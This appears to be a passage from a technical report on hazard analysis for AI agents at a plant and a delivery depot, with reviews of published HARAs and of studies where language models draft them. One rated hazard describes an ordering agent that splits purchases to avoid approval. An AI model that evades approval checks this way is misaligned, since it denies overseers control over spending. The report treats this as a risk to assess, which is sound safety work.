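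Like a second van at the depot, the approval agent doesn't count towards controllability.

### Rating five events at the plant

ASILs apply only to road vehicles, so this report uses the letters below only to rank the events. Controllability is rated C3 unless there is a reason to expect better.

| Event | Rating | Result | Least certain rating | Result if it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ordering agent buys the wrong gasket for an acid line, and the leak burns a technician | S2 E3 C3 | B | Controllability | A at C2, if the storekeeper notices 90% of wrong gaskets |
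| The scheduling agent takes "stopped" to mean "safe to open", and a crew opens a pump under pressure | S3 E4 C3 | D | Controllability | B at C1, if crews test for pressure 99% of the time |
| The scheduling agent postpones the inspection of a stuck relief valve, and a vessel bursts | S3 E1 C3 | A | Controllability | QM at C2, if the planner notices 90% of such delays |
| The ordering agent splits purchases to avoid approval | S1 E4 C1 | QM | Controllability | B at C3, if nobody adds up the orders in time |
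| The ordering agent sends confidential drawings to a supplier | S2 E4 C3 | C | Severity | B at S1, or D at S3 |

The severity ratings for the first three events are defensible because plant staff know what the acid does to skin, what pressure the pumps hold and what would happen if a vessel burst. The exposure ratings for these events are also a reasonable starting point if records show that crews replace gaskets on acid lines twice a month, open pumps on most working days, and see dangerous pressure in a vessel less than once a year. The agents could change how often crews replace gaskets and open pumps by scheduling work differently.

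The C3 controllability rating for those events is a cautious default, and the alternatives in the last column are guesses until somebody tests the storekeeper, the crews and the planner.

For the split purchases, S1 is based on the accounts, but C1 is a guess. It depends on a nightly report adding up each supplier's orders, the planner reading it, and suppliers accepting cancellations for three days. For the drawings, C3 is sound because nobody can recall them, and E4 is sound if the agent contacts suppliers every day. The severity is a guess, and the result could be any of three letters depending on the class chosen.

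The ranking has two faults. It puts a leaked drawing above a burn to a technician, which is a good reason to keep the lists separate. It also puts the vessel burst fourth because overpressure is rare, although a burst could kill more people than the other events combined. The burst needs its own frequency limit, as the depot's fleet restart does.

### Staged tests

Both Gradient Institute reports recommend tests that gradually become more realistic, and the results could replace some of the guesses. The tests in the 2026 report start with a few agents that can take a limited set of actions in an isolated environment. Testers then add complexity as they gain confidence in the controls. They also inject faults where agents pass work to each other, such as a missing agent, a late reply or two contradictory results, and observe whether the group contains the fault or makes it worse.

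The plant could apply this in four steps:

1. Run the agents on last year's requests, with copies of the databases and no connection to suppliers.
2. Let them propose orders and schedules while people carry out the work as before.
3. Let them place small orders that the planner can cancel.
4. Let them schedule jobs that involve pressure or acid, one type at a time.

Without putting a crew at risk, the second step would show how often the scheduling agent wrongly calls a pump safe to open, but not how crews behave once they trust the schedule.

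If a supplier also uses an agent, the two companies should test their agents together. If the supplier refuses, Reid and colleagues suggest simulating a range of plausible agents, though they accept that this is less realistic. Even within one company, testing a whole group of agents is expensive. The same starting point can lead to different outcomes, so testers have to repeat each run, and the number of possible states grows steeply with each added agent.

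### The case for and against integrity levels

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents in power systems, autonomous vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks. It finds the same gaps in each field under different names, including a lack of standard tests and too little human oversight. It proposes a shared framework similar to the graded certification in aviation and car safety.

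Grades would let a plant ask suppliers for a stated level instead of inventing its own tests. The plant could also spend most of its effort on the tasks that can hurt people. The development and review requirements that come with a level can be met without knowing the failure rate.

However, a SIL has a published meaning, so a buyer who reads "SIL 2" on a maintenance agent could reasonably expect fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. No evidence for such agents comes close to supporting that rate. Dropping the number doesn't fully solve the problem, because nobody has long experience of which methods make a language-model agent more dependable.

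An integrity level for each agent would also be a poor guide to the safety of the group. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* that models can fail together even when each complies with its own rules. They propose metrics for this kind of failure, including the time an error takes to reach half the agents, but had not yet tested them. And a SIL applies to a defined safety function, which a general-purpose agent doesn't have.

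The objection seems decisive for the agents, but not for protections in the fixed equipment around them, which don't depend on what the agents have understood. An interlock that stops a pump from restarting while a crew works on it has one defined function, and engineers can assign it a SIL under IEC 61508. They can also put simple rules in the plant's databases, such as rejecting any gasket whose material code doesn't match the line.

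The plant could grade the agents' tasks in words, according to the consequences of an error. Tasks with worse consequences would get stricter checks, but the grades would not imply a failure rate. Ordering office supplies might need only a monthly check. Scheduling work on a pressurised pump might need a person's approval, a test with planted errors after every model update, and a physical pressure test before the crew opens anything.

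For a narrow task, the plant could later set an upper limit on the failure rate, using the same arithmetic as for the depot's scanners. If one version of the agents scheduled 3,000 varied pump jobs in a row without wrongly calling a pump safe to open, the plant could claim with 95% confidence that this version makes the mistake less than once in 1,000 such jobs.

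## Checking a finished analysis, including one drafted by a language model

A finished HARA can contain errors that change its ASILs, and a reviewer can find many of them with simple arithmetic or by comparing tables. Companies seldom publish their analyses, but two published analyses of driverless vehicles are useful for practice. One covers a depot much like the invented example, and the other includes a reason for nearly every rating. The same checks work on drafts from a language model, but those drafts have additional weaknesses.

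### A depot analysis from 2026

In *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System*, Gaurav Pandey, Gregory Stevens and Henry Liu analysed delivery vans that a central computer moves between parking, washing, charging and loading. Lidar and cameras around the depot track every vehicle and pedestrian, and the computer sends each van a path ten times a second. Each van has its own radar and camera, which trigger emergency braking.

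The analysts applied four guide words to each function and listed eight hazards:

- loss of a van's obstacle detection
- loss of its brakes
- unintended acceleration
- a lost radio link
- an intermittent radio link
- loss of the depot's sensors
- a faulty prediction that produces a wrong path
- an emergency stop that does not work

They then derived six safety goals and rated each one in three scenarios. "Slow" means under 10 mph, "fast" means 10 to 25 mph, and "restricted" means the depot limits where people may walk.

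| Safety goal | Slow, restricted | Fast, restricted | Fast, unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van detects obstacles and avoids collisions | QM | QM | B |
| Van's brakes bring it to a full stop | QM | QM | B |
| Speed and acceleration stay within limits | A | A | C |
| Radio link is robust and monitored | QM | QM | A |
| Depot's sensors detect obstacles | QM | A | C |
| Emergency stop is always available | QM | A | C |

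Pandey and colleagues recommend starting with slow vans and restricted access, where no safety goal exceeds ASIL A, and allowing faster driving later. This is sensible, but several steps in the reasoning behind the table are flawed.

### Recalculating the time-out

A van stops if it receives no path for three seconds. Pandey and colleagues chose this time-out because the van's own sensors see 10 metres ahead and they calculated that a van at 15 mph (24 km/h) travels 10 metres in three seconds. It actually travels 20 metres. Braking from that speed at 3 m/s², the wet-floor figure from the invented depot, takes 7.5 of the 10 metres. The remaining 2.5 metres allow a time-out of less than 0.4 seconds. Even at 10 mph, the upper limit of the slow scenario, a van travels more than 13 metres in three seconds.

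The van's obstacle detection still works while the radio is silent, so the long time-out does not make a collision certain. But the time-out is a safety requirement, and the reason given for it is wrong.

The 10-metre sensor range causes a second problem. Pandey and colleagues define the fast mode as one in which the stopping distance exceeds 10 metres, so a van in that mode cannot stop in time for a person first detected 10 metres away. At 25 mph, with half a second before the brakes engage and hard braking at 6 m/s², it would still be travelling at about 19 mph when it reached the person. The first safety goal requires the van to detect obstacles within its stopping distance, which these sensors cannot do in the fast mode.

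### Checking what earned a lower rating

In the fast, unrestricted scenario, the goals for obstacle detection and braking get ASIL B, while three others get ASIL C. Pandey and colleagues attribute the lower rating to the van's emergency braking, which they say makes the situation more controllable even without help from the depot's computer. But emergency braking depends on both the obstacle detector's signal and the van's brakes. If either has failed, emergency braking won't work, so it can't justify a lower rating for those two goals.

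The correct level is uncertain because the analysis does not list the S, E and C classes, but a reviewer can narrow it down. Pandey and colleagues give S3 for the ASIL C goals, so those goals must be either E4 and C2 or E3 and C3. If loss of obstacle detection has the same severity and exposure, removing the credit and using C3 would give ASIL D in the first case and ASIL C in the second. They attribute the ASIL C ratings to "high exposure and low controllability", which does not show which case applies, because S3 with the highest class of both would be ASIL D.

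### Looking for what the tables leave out

A reviewer can next compare the scenarios with the site description. Two speeds and two kinds of access make four combinations, but the table rates only three. It omits slow vans among people who may walk anywhere, although many depots would probably start that way. The conclusion nevertheless says that fast or unrestricted operation needs ASIL B or C measures. The site description also limits vans to 15 mph, while the ratings assume up to 25 mph. A failed speed limiter could explain the higher figure, but then 25 mph would be the result of a fault, not an operating mode.

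Tracing each hazard to a safety goal also shows that faulty prediction, the most important hazard for a depot with a learned planner, has no goal of its own. None of the six goals requires the central computer to send a safe path. The van's obstacle detection might prevent the collision, but nothing limits how often the computer may rely on it.

All eight hazards also end in a collision with a pedestrian. None involves the vans hitting each other or the human-driven service vehicles that share the site, or blocking an emergency route. The requirements point to further events. For example, one requires the central computer to store the last ten seconds of the depot's state so that it can resume after a power failure. If the power is off for five minutes, people may have walked in among the vans, and the stored state will not show them. The published list omits this event, which is event 10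 in the invented depot, the restart among workers.

### An analysis that prints its reasons

*Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* analyses a slow driverless truck that protects motorway roadworks. It is easier to check because Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues printed all 59 rows of their HARA, with a class and a reason for each of S, E and C wherever they found a hazard.

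The team repeated the usual HARA steps in two kinds of loop. One loop changed what the truck was supposed to do. The first design let it steer around obstacles by entering the right-hand traffic lane, but the team dropped this as too difficult for the project. The other loop made the hazards more precise, which led to a separate safety goal for limiting the steering angle. The analysis produced 17 safety goals.

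| Malfunction | Ratings | ASIL |
|---|---|---|
| The driverless truck steers beyond its specified limit | S3 E4 C3 | D |
| The truck brakes fully without anti-lock control while a person drives it to the site | S3 E4 C3 | D |
| It brakes fully with anti-lock control on the same journey | S2 E4 C3 | C |
| The driverless truck drifts slowly into the traffic lane and a car hits it | S3 E4 C1 | B |
| The display shows the wrong operating mode | S2 E4 C1 | A |
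| The driverless truck does not react to a person between it and a stopped vehicle | S2 E2 C1 | QM |

Two of the four ASIL D rows concern the journey to the site, when a person is driving. The automation can still operate the brakes and steering when it should be inactive, and the truck may be moving at 90 km/h instead of 12 km/h. A depot team should therefore also analyse what the driving software could do while a mechanic drives a van manually.

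The reasons for the ratings are published, so a reviewer can test them. For unrequested braking on the road, Stolte and colleagues assumed a driver 35 metres behind the truck who reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². At 90 km/h, that driver needs about 90 metres to stop. If the truck brakes at 4 m/s², it travels 78 metres before stopping, so the car behind stops with about 23 metres to spare. If the truck brakes harder than about 5.7 m/s², the car hits it. These results support the analysis's controllability ratings of C2 for braking at 4 m/s² and C3 for full braking.

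A reviewer can also check whether an error in an uncertain class would change the result. The undetected person is rated QM from S2, E2 and C1, which is two steps below ASIL A. The rating would still be QM if one of these classes were one step too low, but it would be ASIL A if two were.

Printed reasons also help a reviewer find mistakes. For the wrong display, one row describes a truck driver whose view is blocked but who can normally react. It is rated C1, but the same wording is rated C2 elsewhere. In the next row, a collision at a high speed difference is rated S2, but the same wording is rated S3 elsewhere. Correcting either row raises the safety goal for the display from ASIL A to B.

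Another row gives exposure as E0 (incredible) because the operating instructions forbid crews to start the automation without a leading vehicle. Crews can ignore an instruction, so the situation is not incredible. QM is still correct, though it needs a better justification, unless crews ignore the instruction about once a month or more, which would raise exposure to E3 and the goal to ASIL A.

### How far analysts agree

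Some differences between reviewers are legitimate. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees for the same system because they divide it up differently and have seen different failures. A disagreement about a rating is more serious, because the rating determines what the design must achieve.

Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, distinguish variation between experts' ratings from variation in the same expert's ratings over time. They also describe commercial pressure towards lower ASILs. In a workshop, they gave international safety experts rules for choosing severity and controllability classes, then revised the rules based on the results. The rules reduced variation, but where they did not explain something fully,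 experts still interpreted it in their own way.

Agreement among analysts also does not show that a rating is right. If they all follow a rule that assumes people always notice an approaching van, they will choose the same class even if it is wrong.

Published agreement rates vary with the task. In *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two safety engineers checked car HARAs and agreed on about 90% of the entries, and a senior colleague resolved the rest. The two engineers had trained on the same definitions and were reviewing existing ratings, so engineers who start from a blank table would probably agree less often.

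Two studies from AI security give a rough comparison. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people scored threats to a payment system for AI agents after practising on two examples. Their scores put the threat in the same severity band as the original rater's in 111 of 120 cases. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. Their scores matched for 60% of the controls and were within one point of each other for 96.7%.

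In a HARA, a one-step difference in a rating usually changes the ASIL by a level. If two analysts agreed 60% of the time on each of severity, exposure and controllability, and their disagreements were independent, they would agree on all three for only 22% of events. HARA analysts may do better or worse than that. A depot team can measure its own agreement with little effort by having two people rate the same ten events separately before they compare notes.

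### Describing hazards and rating them

Wu and colleagues built SAFARI to test how well language models carry out a HARA. It contains 3,000 cases from industrial projects, all involving the same malfunction, in which a car produces drive force when it should not. Each case gives the model details such as road layout, weather, speeds and the position of other road users. The model first describes the hazardous event, the hazard and the people at risk. It then chooses the S, E and C classes and writes a safety goal and a fault-tolerant time interval.

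The team tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They gave each model three solved cases before every new one. In a second round, each model also had to write out its reasoning first.

Wu and colleagues evaluated the ratings mainly with macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. They also wrote a simple program with fixed rules, such as choosing S3 whenever a pedestrian or cyclist was involved.

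| Rating | Best model's macro-F1 | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 |
| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 |
| Controllability | 0.216 | 0.145 |
| ASIL | 0.261 | 0.171 |

GPT-5.5 had the best ASIL score and chose the right level in 41.5% of cases. The fixed rules beat 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt on controllability.

The models were much better at naming the people at risk. Given only solved cases, all nine scored above 0.95 out of 1. But no model scored above 0.2 for how well its hazardous event matched the expert's chain of causes, so Wu and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that models describe hazards plausibly but rate them poorly. In one case, the expert described a car accelerating downhill towards a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model put the car on a straight road and left out both the slope and the distance. The published summary of that scenario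 does not mention a slope either, so the model may not have been told about it. A reviewer still has to notice the omission, because a slope changes how easily a driver can stop.

The ratings can be too high or too low. In another case, a person crosses 33 metres ahead of a car that is already slowing down. The experts rated controllability C1, which gave ASIL B, but the model rated it C3, which gave ASIL D. That error would make the car more expensive. An incorrect QM is more dangerous because it removes the ASIL. Where the experts had chosen ASIL A, B or C, the models gave QM in 14.9% of cases. The figure rose to 41.0% when the models had to write out their reasoning first, so a long and careful-looking explanation is no reason to trust a rating.

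These results may understate what newer models can do. The experts' ratings probably also reflect company habits that no model could infer from a few details and three examples. But the test made the task easier by supplying the malfunction, so it does not show whether a model would find a hazard that nobody had mentioned. It also included no system resembling a fleet under one planner.

### Earlier drafting systems

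Earlier systems showed that language models could fill in the tables. Shi, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Aegis*, gave several agents the roles of a safety team working on automatic emergency braking. A "manager" drafted the HARA, an "expert" criticised it and a "test engineer" wrote test cases. The fullest version could also look up standards and revise its work. Experienced safety managers and GPT-4o both scored its draft above one from a single GPT-4o model. Both drafts were automated, so the result does not show how either compares with a human team's analysis.

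*Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* compares two groups of four engineers who analysed emergency braking, one with AI and one without. The group without AI took 100 hours and reached 80% coverage of the hazards, while the group with AI took 20 hours and reached 100%. Nobody has a complete list of hazards, so 100% can only mean every hazard on some agreed list. Because there was only one group for each method, the difference may also have come from the engineers. The published table gives an ASIL for each hazard but not the severity, exposure and controllability classes used to determine it, so a reader cannot check the ratings from the group with AI.

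Nouri (2024), in *Accelerating the Design Phase*, points out that emergency braking is a problematic test because analyses of it are public and a model may have seen them in training. He divided HARA into small tasks for a chain of language models and tried the chain on a less familiar function. Nine experts from three companies reviewed the output, and a car maker's HARA team later used an improved version of the chain on an unreleased function. The models misunderstood some specialist terms and had trouble with information in diagrams. A depot team is likely to have similar trouble, since much of the important information about its traffic is on a site map.

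Other studies that Siddique summarises had mixed results. In one, 64% of a model's answers about hazards contained something useful. In another, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote for an STPA. Most of these models are now old, but these results are why the early systems all kept an engineer in the loop.

### A tool that analyses itself

The drafting tool can also create hazards, for example by citing a standard that does not exist or by switching models without notice. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, applied STPA to their own STPA tool and derived 29 principles from the result. Twenty-one are instructions to the model on how to write an analysis. The other eight are requirements for the software around it, such as logging every call and recording the model version.

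A conventional program creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe command, so the tool does not rely on the model to list them all. The model fills in each slot or explains why it does not apply. This ensures that the table is full, but the entries may still be poor. During one test, a model's answers broke off in eight slots, and the tool recorded them as "not applicable". The log shows the technical failure, but a reviewer who reads only the table could mistake it for a judgement that there is no hazard.

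Tetteh and colleagues had five models analyse an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller, using the same instructions and settings. The average number of unsafe control actions listed per system ranged from 45 to 183, depending on the model. The longer lists could contain more real hazards or more repetition, and the counts alone don't show which. Most models gave stable counts when the runs were repeated, but a model can leave out the same hazard every time.

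Giving the model the 21 writing principles raised its average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2 on 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes such as invented citations. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

The self-analysis is weaker evidence. A pair of strong models produced text that matched all eight governance principles, and a weaker pair matched three. But the measure searches for certain words, and the weaker pair matched six when given no principles. Tetteh and colleagues report this and acknowledge that no practising safety engineers have scored the tool's analyses. A tool that checks itself can catch a missing log entry or a vague requirement, but it is unreliable for deciding whether an ambulance belongs in the hazard list.

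### Letting engineers go first

Siddique describes four ways a draft can weaken its reviewers' search for hazards. Reviewers think in the draft's categories, spend most of their effort (60% to 70%, he estimates) checking what the draft contains, doubt a hazard that only they have noticed, and get less time because the draft arrived so quickly.

These effects multiply. Suppose engineers working alone would find 70% of the hazards, and a model would find 60%. If they work separately and their omissions are independent, together they find 88%. Now suppose the engineers start from the model's draft. Its categories leave them with 80% of their usual ability to find new hazards, they have 40% of their time left to search, and they keep 90% of what they find. Their own search then finds 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9, or about 20% of the hazards. Combined with the draft, that makes 68%, slightly less than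 the 70% they would have found alone.

The figures are invented. Siddique's account is a theory, although it draws on experiments about how people use automated advice, and it gives a practical reason to change the order of work. At the depot, the engineers could list hazards from the site map first and then ask a model what they missed. They would rate the events themselves and use an ordinary program to look up the ASILs. Khastgir and colleagues consider a second human team too expensive for car makers, but a model that has not seen the first list costs very little. The model's check is less independent if the engineers used the same model earlier.

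### Questions for a reviewer

| Question | Fault behind it |
|---|---|
| Does every ASIL come with its S, E and C classes and a reason for each? | The depot analysis prints only the ASILs, so loss of obstacle detection could be C or D |
| Do the speeds, times and distances agree? | At 15 mph, a three-second time-out lets a van travel 20 metres instead of 10 |
| Would each safeguard that lowers a rating still work after the fault in that row? | Emergency braking lowers the rating for losing the detector and brakes that it needs |
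| Do the ratings cover every combination of conditions and respect the site's limits? | Slow vans among pedestrians have no rating, and a 15 mph site has ratings for 25 mph |
| Does the list include collisions between vehicles, blocked routes and restarts? | All eight hazards at the depot end with a van hitting a pedestrian |
| Does each hazard lead to a safety goal that would prevent it? | A wrong path from the central computer has no goal of its own |
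| Do rows with the same reason have the same class? | Two inconsistent rows give the roadworks truck's display ASIL A instead of B |
| Does a low exposure class depend on people obeying an instruction? | The truck analysis uses E0 because crews are not supposed to start it without a leading vehicle |
| Has an engineer checked every QM in a model's draft? | Models in SAFARI gave QM to 15% to 41% of the events that needed an ASIL |
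| Does every "not applicable" have a reason? | A drafting tool used the label for eight answers that had broken off |
| Has anyone compared the draft with a list made separately? | Five models given the same task averaged between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system |
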